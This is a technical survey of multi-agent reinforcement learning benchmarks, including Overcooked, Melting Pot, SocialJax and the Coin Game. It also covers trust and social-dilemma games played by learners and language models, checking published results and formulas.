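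The measure behind these figures tests whether one agent's information helps predict another's action beyond what the second agent has itself seen and done. An agent that acts on its own can use only what it has seen and done, so if the researchers could account for all of that exactly, the first agent's information would never help. A positive result must therefore come from an incomplete summary of the second agent's history or from estimation error. The last column does not have this problem, because it leaves out what the agent sees at the moment it acts, which can reveal what its teammate has just done.

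The results on memory are easier to interpret, but they apply only to agents playing with their training partners. Memory never helps these agents in OvercookedV2, even though one chef has to learn the recipe from the other. A likely explanation is that, in the code Gessler and colleagues observed, one chef signals the recipe by leaving an ingredient on the counter. The ingredient stays there, so the partner can look at it again instead of remembering it. A chef playing with a stranger would have to remember which signals had led to a correct delivery, but the audit did not test this.

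Memory helps agents on the original SMAX maps, but this does not prove that they remember anything about the battle. They may only be using memory to count time steps, which is all an agent needs to replay a fixed sequence of actions. The simplest way to find out is to train a set of agents that see only the current time step, as Ellis and colleagues did. Researchers can run the same test on their own environments.

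### Which algorithms fail where

The two main comparisons of algorithms test agents only with the partners they trained with, so they measure how well the algorithms find a good joint plan. Papoudakis and colleagues compared nine algorithms in 2020. Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues compared eleven on harder tasks in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025).

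Many of these algorithms belong to one of two families. Value decomposition methods, such as QMIX and QPLEX, estimate the reward the whole team can expect from a joint action and divide it into one part per agent, so that each agent can choose its own action. In the actor-critic methods MAA2C and MAPPO, each agent learns a policy while a central network estimates how well the whole team is doing. The table gives some of the 2025 results. The warehouse is a grid where robots earn a reward only after delivering a requested shelf.

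| Task | QMIX | QPLEX | MAA2C | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 12 × 12 grid, 2 agents | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Foraging, 20 × 20 grid, 5 agents | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Foraging, 11 × 11 grid, 3 agents | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Warehouse, small hard version, 4 agents | 0.01 | 0.94 | 1.38 | 4.14 |
| Overcooked, Cramped Room | 0 | 87 | 287 | 280 |
| Overcooked, Asymmetric Advantages | 300 | 0 | 488 | 0.3 |
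| Overcooked, Coordination Ring | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.07 |

Value decomposition does well with two foragers but poorly with five on a larger grid. The same pattern appeared in the 2020 comparison, where QMIX scored 0.09 and MAA2C 0.87 on a 15 × 15 grid with three agents, although QMIX was among the best methods in most of the SMAC battles. Because value decomposition learned nothing in their warehouse, Papoudakis and colleagues concluded that it needs frequent rewards. But in the later study, QPLEX, also a value decomposition method, learned to make deliveries in another hard version of the warehouse with four robots.

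Grid size is not a reliable guide to difficulty. On the 11 × 11 grid with three foragers, ten of the eleven algorithms scored zero and QMIX scored only 0.08. Three methods that reward agents for exploring had done very well in SMAC or a football simulator, but they did worse than the standard methods on most of the other tasks. Papadopoulos and colleagues take this as a sign that researchers have been tuning their methods to a few popular benchmarks.

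Papadopoulos and colleagues also list Coordination Ring among the tasks that no current method can solve. But Gessler and colleagues' agents scored 214 there with ordinary PPO, a close relative of MAPPO, so the layout is not beyond these methods. The failure probably comes from the set-up, since Papadopoulos and colleagues mostly used default or previously published settings without extensive tuning, and their version of the game gives few rewards to learn from. Their other Overcooked scores also differ from those of Gessler and colleagues. Their best result in Asymmetric Advantages is 488, compared with 278 for Gessler and colleagues, so scores from the two versions can't be compared directly.

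Training time varies as much as the scores. In Overcooked, MAA2C took an average of 19 hours to train, QMIX three and a half days, and EMC, which uses an exploration reward, more than 13 days. MAA2C was also among the most consistent methods, so it is a reasonable first choice for a new team game. If it fails, it is worth trying more frequent rewards and different settings before concluding that the agents cannot coordinate.

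## Suites of social dilemmas, and how to check that a game is one

When each agent has its own reward, it may gain by grabbing resources or leaving the work to others. Researchers call a game with such incentives a sequential social dilemma if it unfolds over many time steps. The Melting Pot and SocialJax suites collect games of this kind. Several are named after two-player games, such as the stag hunt or the prisoner's dilemma. A grid game has no payoff table to inspect, so researchers have to measure whether its incentives match those of the two-player game.

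### Filling in a payoff table from play

Leibo and colleagues build the table by training two kinds of policy and having them play each other. In their game Gathering, two players collect apples worth 1 point each, and each apple grows back after a set delay. A player can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival for a set time. Hits earn no points, so the only reason to fire is to collect apples without competition.

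The researchers trained agents under many combinations of the two delays. Agents fired more often where apples were scarce or where a removal lasted long. The researchers classed policies from the peaceful settings as cooperators and those from the violent settings as defectors. To fill in the table for a setting, they drew two policies of each kind, matched them for one episode, and entered the rewards in the cell for that pairing. They repeated this until the average rewards settled. These averages serve as R, S, T and P, which can then be checked against the four conditions for a payoff table.

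Most of the dilemmas they found in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas. Greed is present because a player who removes a peaceful rival gets all the apples. Fear is present because a peaceful player with an aggressive rival never has time alone in the orchard, while two aggressive players each get some by taking turns removing each other. In their other game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and the reward is larger if both are close by when it is caught. Wolfpack produced prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and games of chicken, depending on how close the second wolf had to be and the size of the reward for a joint capture. A description of a Wolfpack test is therefore incomplete without those two settings.

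Formally, a sequential social dilemma in this sense consists of a Markov game, a set of cooperating policies and a set of defecting policies. The same game can be a dilemma for one choice of policies and not for another. Cooperation comes in degrees, so researchers choose cut-offs on some measure, such as how often an agent fires. Policies between the cut-offs belong to neither set.

A payoff table filled in this way reflects agents' skill as well as their willingness to cooperate. The cooperators in Gathering trained where apples were plentiful and may harvest poorly where they are scarce, which would lower R and S for reasons unrelated to the dilemma. Skill also affects what agents learn. Larger neural networks made agents defect more in Gathering, where the difficult part is aiming the beam, and less in Wolfpack, where the difficult part is hunting together.

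### Schelling diagrams for larger groups

A table with four entries can't describe a game with seven players, because the reward for cooperating depends on how many others cooperate. A Schelling diagram instead plots two lines, the average reward of an agent that cooperates and that of an agent that defects, against the number of *other* agents that cooperate. The game has fear if the defection line is higher at the left end, where few others cooperate, and greed if it is higher at the right end, where many do.

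Two-player games give the smallest possible diagrams, with two points on each line. The table reads them off from the payoffs used earlier.

| | Other player defects | Other player cooperates | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | cooperate 0, defect 1 | cooperate 4, defect 3 | fear |
| Prisoner's dilemma | cooperate 0, defect 1 | cooperate 3, defect 4 | fear and greed |
| Chicken | cooperate 1, defect 0 | cooperate 3, defect 4 | greed |

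In the stag hunt, the lines cross halfway between the two points, and this crossing is the critical belief, p* = 1/2.

*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applies a three-part test to groups of N agents. Let C(k) and D(k) be the average rewards of cooperators and defectors when k of the N agents cooperate.

- Mutual cooperation must beat mutual defection: C(N) > D(0).
- Mutual cooperation must beat being exploited: C(N) > C(1). The paper has C(0) here, but a group without cooperators has no cooperator's reward, so the lone cooperator is presumably what it means.
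- Fear or greed must be present: defectors earn more than cooperators when few agents cooperate, or when many do.

The paper's formula for the third condition compares D(k) with C(k), the rewards of a defector and a cooperator in the same group. An agent deciding what to do should compare D(k) with C(k + 1), because its own cooperation raises the count by one. Suppose that contributing to a project takes 1 point from an agent and gives each of seven agents, including itself, 1.5 points. In any mixed group the defectors are 1 point ahead of the contributors, so the formula indicates both fear and greed. Yet an agent that switches to contributing gains 0.5 points whatever the others do, so there is no dilemma (computed). The paper's diagrams avoid this error by plotting C(k + 1) against D(k), and anyone repeating the test should use that comparison.

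The many-player test also omits the turn-taking condition (2R > T + S), so a game can pass even if the group does best when only some members cooperate.

### Melting Pot

Melting Pot tests how agents behave among unfamiliar agents. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) builds each test, called a *scenario*, from a *substrate*, which is the map with its objects and rules, and a *background population* of previously trained agents. Researchers may train their own agents on the substrate without limit, but never with the background population, and the agents can't train during the test.

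The first release had 21 substrates and more than 80 scenarios, with two to sixteen players and usually about eight. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes the second release, which has over 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. Some substrates are competitive or give all players a common reward, but in most the players' interests partly align.

The scenarios vary the share of unfamiliar background agents in the group. In visitor mode, the background agents are the majority, and the agents under test have to fit in with their established habits. In resident mode, the tested agents are the majority and must keep cooperating when a few background agents join. A third kind of scenario fills every place with copies of a single agent to test what happens if everyone behaves as it does, so an agent that relies on others to do half the work fails.

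The score is the average reward of the tested agents alone, so a high score does not always mean cooperation. In Clean Up, for example, seven players earn 1 point for each apple they eat, but apples stop growing if a nearby river gets too dirty, and players must leave the orchard to clean it. In one scenario, three tested agents join four background agents that clean most of the time and never retaliate, so the tested agents do best by eating apples. In another, a single background agent cleans only while at least two others are cleaning, so the tested agents have to do some of the cleaning themselves.

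The substrates with "in the matrix" in their names turn payoff tables into games in which players move around. In the eight-player stag hunt, players collect tokens for stag or hare and then confront each other with a beam. The mix of tokens in a player's inventory determines how strongly it counts as hunting stag. With the stag hunt payoffs above, two players who each hold three stag tokens and one hare token would each earn 2.875, instead of the 4 they would earn with only stag tokens (computed). A player can see its own inventory but not its partner's, so it has to guess from what the partner has been picking up.

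Rules outside the payoff table can change the dilemma. By default in the first release, whoever earns less in an encounter leaves the game for 200 of the 1,000 steps, and in a tie the player hit by the beam leaves. When a stag hunter meets a hare hunter, the stag hunter therefore always leaves. When both players hunt the same animal, each leaves half the time if they are equally quick to fire. If a player loses 1 point of reward by leaving, p* rises from 1/2 to 3/4 for the payoffs above. If the loss is 2 points, hunting stag never has the higher expected payoff (both results computed). The critical belief calculated from the payoff table alone is therefore too low for the game the agents play.

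Melting Pot scores run from 0 for the worst agent to 1 for the best. In most scenarios, the worst is an agent that acts at random and the best is an "exploiter", which trained directly on that scenario. These scaled scores can mislead. Agapiou and colleagues warn that in the game Coins the random agent did so badly that all the others appeared to do well, although none had learned to cooperate. In one set of kitchen scenarios, the random agent had the best score because it stayed out of the cook's way. The unscaled rewards and recordings are worth checking before drawing conclusions from a scaled score.

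### Training on the group's reward

In stag hunts between two learners, joint hunting became more likely when an agent valued its partner's reward. Melting Pot is a harder test of this remedy because agents meet new partners that do not adapt. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues trained three algorithms on each agent's own reward and again on the group's average reward. Overall, the versions trained on group reward did worse with new partners. In the eight-player stag hunt, two of them matched the selfish versions during training but scored closer to random with new partners. They had met only cooperators in training, so they had never learned to deal with a defector. In Clean Up, however, only agents trained on group reward learned to do much better than random.

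Agapiou and colleagues repeated the comparison a year later and again found that group reward led to lower scores overall. Their result for Clean Up also matched the first study, but their result for the stag hunt did not. Agents trained on group reward did best in the matrix versions of the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, and in two of the three apple-harvesting games. The second study used three training runs per substrate instead of one, changed two of the algorithms and added new scenarios, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered. The evidence that group reward makes agents easy to exploit in a stag hunt is therefore weak, although the mechanism is plausible.

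Neither score includes the effect on the other players. In the first study, the background agents earned more on average when they played with agents trained on group reward. A team that cares about how its agents affect the people around them should also report the background agents' average earnings.

### SocialJax

SocialJax rebuilds nine of these games to run on a graphics processor. Each agent sees an 11 × 11 block of squares.

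| Environment | Agents | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 2 | any coin gives its collector 1; if it has the partner's colour, the partner loses 2 |
| Commons Harvest: Open | 7 | apples give 1 and grow back only if others remain nearby |
| Commons Harvest: Closed | 7 | the same, with the apples in two rooms that have one entrance each |
| Commons Harvest: Partnership | 7 | the same, with two entrances to each room |
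| Clean Up | 7 | apples give 1 and grow only while agents keep the river clean |
| Coop Mining | 6 | iron gives 1 to a lone miner; gold gives 8 to each of two to four miners who strike it within 3 steps |
| Mushrooms | 5 | red gives 1 to the eater; green gives 2, split among all; blue gives 3, split among the others; orange costs everyone 0.2 |
| Gift Refinement | 5 | tokens give 1 each when consumed; giving them away triples them, at most twice |
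| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | 4 or 5 (the paper gives both) | agents collect "cooperate" or "defect" tokens and compare them when they meet |

In Commons Harvest, which is unrelated to the two-player game Harvest, how fast an apple regrows depends on how many apples remain within two squares. The average wait, computed from the published probabilities, is 40 steps with three or more apples, 200 with two and 1,000 with one. With none, the patch never regrows. A lone agent has no reason to take the last apple until the episode is nearly over, but in a group, another agent may take it first.

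Anyone moving between Melting Pot and SocialJax should compare the rules first. In Melting Pot, mining gold takes exactly two miners, and eating an orange mushroom penalizes only the player who eats it. SocialJax's published formula for Clean Up also needs checking, because with the paper's definitions of the thresholds, apples would grow faster as the river got dirtier.

The main attraction of SocialJax is speed. On one Nvidia A100 processor, a billion steps of Coins take less than 3 hours. Guo and colleagues estimate that the same number would take about 150 hours with RLlib and 1,300 hours with Stable-Baselines3, the two training libraries that support Melting Pot. They extrapolated those two figures from shorter runs, and the comparison is inexact because Melting Pot's agents receive an image of 88 × 88 pixels, while SocialJax's agents receive a grid of object codes. The loss of detail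 probably matters little, since all the academic entrants in the 2023 Melting Pot Contest shrank each square to a single pixel. The gain comes from running thousands of copies of a game at once. A single copy of Coins is slower in SocialJax, at 2,000 steps a second compared with 12,000 in the original.

### How much reward agents must share

Guo and colleagues also measured how much agents must care about each other before a group does well. Under their *reward exchange*, each agent keeps a share s of its own reward and splits the rest equally among the n − 1 others. The useful quantity is the ratio between the value an agent places on a point for one other agent and on a point for itself:

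ratio = (1 − s) / (s × (n − 1)).

A ratio of 0 means individual reward, and a ratio of 1 means common reward. In a group of seven, an agent with a ratio of 0.5 keeps a quarter of what it earns (computed). The table gives the average returns.

| Environment | Individual | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
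| Harvest: Closed | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
| Harvest: Partnership | 69 | 136 | 292 | 328 | 342 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Mushrooms | 232 | 342 | 415 | 410 | 398 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | 144 | 233 | 260 | 226 | 227 |

If an action loses an agent 1 point and gains the others B points in total, it becomes worthwhile once the ratio exceeds 1/B. An agent that leaves a coin of its partner's colour gives up 1 point, saves the partner 2 and usually lets the partner collect the coin for another 1, so B is 3 and the threshold is 1/3. The returns in Coins fit this well, since they are still low at 0.25 and level off at 0.5. Eating a blue mushroom instead of a red one also loses the agent 1 point and gains the others 3, and the returns in Mushrooms also level off at 0.5.

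**Coop Mining** needs the least sharing. Each gold miner receives 8 points, so an agent that gives up one piece of iron to try for gold needs someone to join it only one time in eight to break even (computed, ignoring the time spent waiting). Selfish agents already have a good reason to cooperate and need little extra incentive, so a method that succeeds here has overcome only a weak dilemma.

**Gift Refinement** is at the other extreme, and its returns keep rising all the way to common reward. Guo and colleagues attribute this to an especially strong incentive to free-ride. But a giver loses 1 point and the recipient gains 3, so the threshold is again 1/3, and above it a gift is worthwhile even if nothing is given in return. The remaining difficulty may be in learning, because an agent has to find someone to give to, and the gift yields points only when the recipient consumes it. If selfish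 agents consume every token without passing it on, one gift per token would raise their 105 points to 315, and two would raise them to 945 (computed). At a ratio of 0.5, the groups earned 299, which suggests they got stuck at about one gift per token. They earned much more only under common reward.

In **Clean Up**, too much reward sharing hurts performance. Selfish agents earn nothing because hardly anyone cleans. Under common reward, agents do clean, but each gets the same signal whether it cleaned, ate apples or stood still, so it is hard to learn from the reward how much its own actions contributed. Guo and colleagues suggest that keeping some individual reward makes it easier to learn which actions helped. The location of the peak at 0.5 is imprecise, since the standard deviation is 340 there and 410 at 0.75, but groups can clearly achieve more than they do under common reward.

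The three versions of **Commons Harvest** differ mainly at a ratio of 0.25, where the groups earned 191 in Closed, 136 in Partnership and 70 in Open. This order matches the number of agents it takes to protect the apples. One agent can guard a room in Closed, which has one entrance per room. Partnership has two entrances per room, so it takes two agents, and in Open everyone has to hold back. Partnership is also the best version for studying trust, because each guard has to rely on the other to hold its door and not strip the trees.

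### When the name and the diagram disagree

Guo and colleagues assign each environment to a classical dilemma and draw its Schelling diagram. Five of the nine environments belong to classes that have a standard pattern of fear and greed.

| Environment | Class in the paper | Pattern of that class | What the diagram shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | prisoner's dilemma | fear and greed | fear |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | prisoner's dilemma | fear and greed | mainly greed |
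| Mushrooms | chicken | greed | fear |
| Coop Mining | stag hunt | fear | mainly greed |
| Gift Refinement | stag hunt | fear | fear |

Only Gift Refinement fits its class. The other four games are all classed as a tragedy of the commons, the overuse of a shared resource, but the motive to defect is fear in the harvest games and greed in Clean Up.

The choice of policies probably explains most of the mismatches. The cooperators in these diagrams are agents trained on common reward, and the defectors are agents trained on individual reward. In Coop Mining, the agents trained on individual reward still mined 57% as much gold as those trained on common reward (computed). They mine gold when a partner is nearby and also take the iron that the cooperators neglect, so they unsurprisingly earn more. A hare hunter would leave the gold alone, and a policy that mined only iron might well produce the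 diagram of a stag hunt.

Judging by its rules, Coins appears to be a prisoner's dilemma. If there is one coin of each colour, and two players who want the same coin each get it half the time, then R is 1, S is −0.5, T is 1.5 and P is 0, which gives both fear and greed (computed). In the SocialJax diagram, however, an agent with a cooperating partner does better by cooperating too. The sampled defectors again defected only partly. Based on the published returns and coin counts, they took about 101 coins of their own colour and 62 of their partner's, whereas agents that ignored colour would take equal numbers (computed, assuming that both figures describe the same agents). They may also have been less skilled at collecting coins.

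Even with perfect play, the same rules can produce different dilemmas depending on how cooperation is defined. Suppose two players in Gift Refinement hold one token each. If a cooperator gives its token away once and then consumes whatever it has received, the payoffs are R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If a cooperator also passes on the tokens it receives, two cooperators get 9 points each, while a defector who meets such a cooperator still gets only 4. The game is then a stag hunt with a p* of 1/6 (all computed).

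Cooperators that respond to bad behaviour can remove greed altogether. Some of the background agents in Melting Pot's version of Coins take only their own colour whatever happens, and the best reply to them is to take everything. Others retaliate. The more generous of these wait until the partner has taken three coins of the wrong colour within 150 steps, then take every coin they can for the next 150. The best reply to them is to cooperate, so a Schelling diagram would show greed if it were drawn with the first kind of agent but not with the second.

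The name of a training method can mislead, just as the name of a game can. SocialJax includes social value orientation, a method that penalises an agent when the balance between its own reward and the average reward of the others departs from a target angle. Guo and colleagues call an angle of 0° "individualistic", but at 0° an agent is penalised whenever the others earn anything, which is closer to spite than to selfishness. In Mushrooms, groups trained this way earned about 6 points, compared with 232 for agents that maximised their own reward. At 90°, the "altruistic" setting, agents in the open harvest game left more apples on the map than any other group, but they earned 255 points, compared with 420 for agents trained on a common reward. SocialJax measures cooperation in that game by the number of apples left, which also rises when agents are too reluctant to eat.

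Researchers should therefore state how they trained both sets of policies and repeat the diagram with at least one other set of cooperators, preferably including some that retaliate. It also helps to use an exploiter, as in Melting Pot, by training a new agent on its own reward among fixed cooperators. If the agent learns to defect, the game has greed. This test does not depend on how skilled the sampled defectors are, but it requires an extra training run for each point on the line.

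### What the Coin Game fails to test

Researchers often use Coins, or the Coin Game, to study reciprocity, because an agent that remembers what its partner took can reward or punish it. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2023) argues that simple strategies succeed in the game without remembering, rewarding or punishing what the partner did. The paper studies opponent shaping, in which an agent learns to influence how its partner learns. The partner in these experiments improves its policy after every episode without accounting for the other agent's influence.

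The methods they compare differ in memory. The Good Shepherd acts only on its current observation. Shaper, their own method, has memory that covers both the current episode and earlier ones with the same partner. M-FOS also has both kinds of memory, but its memory goes back only one episode. The table gives the average reward per episode over 100 runs, first for the shaping agent and then for its partner.

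| Method | Coin Game | Prisoner's dilemma in the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Good Shepherd | 5.44, −4.17 | 16.16, 24.35 |
| Shaper | 4.63, −3.35 | 22.44, 21.49 |
| M-FOS (evolutionary training) | 3.13, 2.27 | 15.49, 23.88 |

In the Coin Game, the agent without memory earned the most for itself. Reciprocity requires some record of what the partner did, so a high score in this game can't be evidence of reciprocity. In the larger prisoner's dilemma, Shaper earned much more than the agent without memory, and the pair's combined earnings were also higher.

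The partner's reward matters as much as the learner's. The two best scores in the Coin Game came from exploiting the partner. Together, the Good Shepherd and its partner earned 1.27 points, while M-FOS and its partner earned 5.40 (computed). A paper that reports only the learner's reward could present the most exploitative agent as the most successful, which is fair in a study of influence but not in a study of cooperation.

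Researchers still use the small version of the game. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) uses a 3 × 3 grid whose edges wrap around, one coin of each colour, and episodes of 16 steps, of which 15 count. No coin is ever more than two moves away (computed), so agents have little to plan. Melting Pot's generous retaliators count offences over 150 steps, ten times the 15 that count here, so testing whether an agent can earn and keep such a partner's cooperation requires the longer game.

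## Trust games and language-model agents

In Gift Refinement any agent can give or receive, whereas the investment game assigns these roles to different players. Thousands of people have played the investment game in laboratories, and researchers have since tried versions of it with reinforcement learners and language models.

### The investment game

Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, designed the game to rule out reputation, contracts and the threat of punishment as reasons to invest. Each player starts with $10. The sender passes on an amount A between $0 and $10, the experimenter triples it, and the receiver returns an amount B. They end up with

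sender: 10 − A + B

receiver: 10 + 3A − B.

If the sender passes on all $10, the receiver holds $40. If the receiver then returns $15, the sender ends up with $15 and the receiver with $25, so both are better off than at the start. But in a single round, a selfish receiver returns nothing. A sender who expects this does best by sending nothing, since sending A dollars would leave it with 10 − A. Both finish with $10, although they could have shared $40. Starting from the last decision and working back in this way is called backward induction, as EconPort's *Investment Game* explains.

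People behaved differently in the experiment, where 30 of the 32 senders passed on some money, according to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a summary on an economics teaching site. They sent $5.16 on average, and five of them sent everything. Receivers returned an average of about $4.66. (The summary prints $4.56, but its average loss of $0.50 for senders implies the higher figure.) That is 30% of the tripled money (computed), just under the third that senders needed to break even. But returns varied widely. Of the 28 receivers whose partners had sent more than $1, 12 returned at most $1 and another 12 returned more than their partner had sent.

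Another 28 pairs read a summary of these results before they played. Senders passed on slightly more ($5.36 on average) and got back $6.46, so they now made a profit. However, the increase in the amount sent was not statistically significant, and the evidence for the increase in returns was weak.

The amount sent is an imperfect measure of trust, because some people give money away expecting nothing back. Researchers check for this with a dictator game, in which the receiver cannot return anything. Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, report that senders have lost money on average in many studies, and that comparisons with dictator games suggest trust accounts for only a small part of what they send. The same control works for artificial agents. If a language model sends $5 when the receiver can return money and $4 when it can't, only the extra dollar is evidence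 of trust.

Comparisons with human averages also require care. In *Trust games*, a meta-analysis of 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants, Johnson and Mislin (2011) found that the amount people send depends on whether their partner is simulated. How people treat each other may therefore be a poor guide to how they would treat a program.

### What makes trust pay

Trust can pay for a selfish sender if something gives the receiver a reason to return money. The simplest addition is **repetition**. Suppose the sender passes on all $10 every round until the receiver keeps the money, and never sends again after that. The receiver returns a share w of the tripled $30, and the chance of another round is always δ. A loyal receiver gains (1 − w) × 30 in each round, or (1 − w) × 30 / (1 − δ) in total on average. A disloyal one gains 30 once. Loyalty pays if

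δ ≥ w.

If the receiver returns half, another round must be at least 50% likely (computed). The sender needs that chance to be above 1/3 for repetition to support this arrangement. The players also must not know which round is the last, because a selfish receiver would keep the money in that round, and the same reasoning would then apply to each earlier round.

With **reputation**, the receiver meets a new sender each time, but each sender can see what the receiver did before. The same condition applies if every later sender refuses to deal with a receiver who once kept the money. Reputation therefore depends on many strangers using the record in the same way.

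A **contract** changes the payoffs. For example, the players might agree that a receiver who returns less than $15 must pay the sender $16. A receiver with $40 then keeps $25 by returning $15 and $24 by returning nothing, so the receiver does better by returning the $15, even in a single round.

A **mediator** makes decisions for players who delegate them. Suppose it announces that it will send $10 and return $15 if both players delegate, but will send nothing and return nothing for a player who delegates alone. If one player delegates, the other gains by delegating too, because a receiver gets $25 instead of $10 and a sender gets $15 instead of at most $10 (computed).

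Contracts and mediators need someone to enforce them. They also reduce the need for trust, because the sender no longer has to believe that the receiver will act against its own interest.

### When reinforcement learners trust

In *Decoding trust*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that two simple learners can come to trust each other without contracts or mediators. In their version of the trust game, the sender has 1 unit. If it keeps the unit, it earns 1 and the receiver earns 0. If it sends the unit, the receiver gets 3 units and either returns half, so that each earns 1.5, or keeps all 3, leaving the sender with 0.

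The players swap roles every round and learn by Q-learning, with separate estimates for each role. Both can base their choice on the previous round. The learning rate and the discount factor affected the outcome. The learning rate determines how far one new reward moves an estimate, so an agent with a high rate quickly forgets earlier experience. The discount factor determines how much weight the agent gives to future rewards.

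Trust became common only with a low learning rate and a high discount factor. In a typical successful case, the learning rate was 0.1 and the discount factor 0.9. Trust fell at first, because receivers often kept the money and senders lost by investing. After about 100 rounds, senders had learned to refuse a partner that had just kept the money. This made keeping it less profitable, so receivers began to repay and senders invested more.

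The discount factor works here like the chance of another round. With alternating roles, if one betrayal ended all trust in this game, a player would need a discount factor of at least 0.63 to prefer repaying. The learners use 0.9, well above this threshold.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that learning from one's own experience is enough to produce trust, without an outside mechanism such as reputation. But their experiment already includes repetition, since the same two players meet every round and remember the previous round. The result is good evidence that learners can discover how to use repetition, but it doesn't show that they would trust a stranger in a single round. The agents also began with a very high exploration rate, and still had a 40% chance (computed) of acting at random around round 100, when trust started to recover. A replication should use the same exploration schedule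 or test whether it matters.

In *Towards Machines that Trust*, Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz (2023) trained reinforcement learners on the trust game under a range of settings and gave a mathematical account of how trust emerges. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes later work that adds reputation to Q-learning among neighbours on a grid.

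### Four mechanisms in CoopEval

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts in four games played by language models, each instructed to maximize its own points.

- In the **Prisoner's Dilemma**, the payoffs are R = 2, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 1.
- In the **Traveler's Dilemma**, two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns its own price plus $2, and the other earns the cheaper price minus $2. Each seller does best to undercut the other by $1 until both reach $2.
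- In the **Trust Game**, the sender has already entrusted $1 and decides whether to add $4. The receiver's business quadruples the money, and the receiver either splits the result equally or keeps it. It makes this choice without seeing what the sender did.
- In the **Public Goods** game, each of three players keeps one unit or puts it into a pool. The pool grows by half and all three share it, so a player gets back only half of what it puts in.

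The table gives the payoffs per player. The last column shows how likely another round must be for cooperation to be worthwhile if one defection ends cooperation for good.

| Game | All cooperate | All defect | One player defects on cooperators | Chance of another round needed (computed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1/2 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 5 | 2 | 6 | 1/4 |
| Trust Game | 10 | 4 | 20 (receiver) | 5/8 |
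| Public Goods | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |

Unlike in the investment game, the receiver in this Trust Game can't see the sender's choice, so it can't reward that choice in the same round. If the sender adds the $4, it earns $10 when the receiver shares and nothing otherwise. If it holds back, it earns $6 or $4. The sender should therefore add the money only if it is at least 50% sure that the receiver will share (computed from these payoffs).

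The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. All date from 2024 or 2025, so newer models may behave differently. Every model played with every other and with copies of itself, three times per combination, making more than 50,000 decisions in total.

In the repeated games, the models were told that another round was 80% likely and were shown the results of the last three rounds. The simpler version of the reputation games showed each model its new partner's recent games. The fuller version added the recent games of that partner's earlier partners, which can reveal whether a defection was a justified punishment. In the games with mediators or contracts, each model wrote a proposal, all players voted, and each player then decided whether to accept the winning proposal.

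The results below are computed from the average payoffs, on a scale from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates).

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | Public Goods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 6% | 9% | 3% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 36% | 89% | 33% | 59% |
| Reputation, simple | 41% | 4% | 67% | 17% | 32% |
| Reputation, fuller | 36% | 2% | 43% | 10% | 23% |
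| Mediator | 83% | 67% | 81% | 47% | 69% |
| Contract | 84% | 71% | 78% | 88% | 80% |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Public Goods, these percentages are also cooperation rates, because each cooperative choice adds the same amount to the total. In the Traveler's Dilemma, they measure how far the lower price rose from $2 toward $5. In the Trust Game, they measure only how often the sender added the $4. The players' total is 20 whether the receiver shares the money or keeps it all, so a group in which every sender was cheated would also score 100%. A researcher needs the payoffs for each role to find out whether senders gained by trusting.

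Without a mechanism, GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in three of the games, while the other models nearly always defected. Earlier studies had linked defection to training for reasoning, but here the models that did not reason step by step defected too.

The strength of the incentive does not explain where repetition worked. The Traveler's Dilemma requires the lowest chance of another round to sustain cooperation and the Trust Game requires the highest, yet repetition worked much better in the Trust Game. In the Traveler's Dilemma, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round, before any partner had given them a reason to.

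Reputation was the least effective mechanism, and in the Traveler's Dilemma it did no better than having no mechanism. The models often defected against partners that had just defected, as the theory requires, but they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. More information and a longer history reduced cooperation further. So did a higher chance of another round, although it should encourage cooperation. Changing partners may also spread mistrust, since a few defectors can damage the records of everyone who punishes them by defecting.

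Tewolde and colleagues prove that each mechanism can support full cooperation among rational players in all four games, provided that the fuller version of reputation is used and the history is long enough. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under every mechanism. The low scores for reputation therefore come from how these models play, and a different population might do better.

The researchers tested this by simulating users who gradually switch to better-scoring models, which changed how common each model was but not the models themselves. With repetition, mediators or contracts, the result rose to at least 99% as weaker players such as GPT-4o became rare. With no mechanism, it fell to 2%. They could not run the simulation for reputation because partners changed every round.

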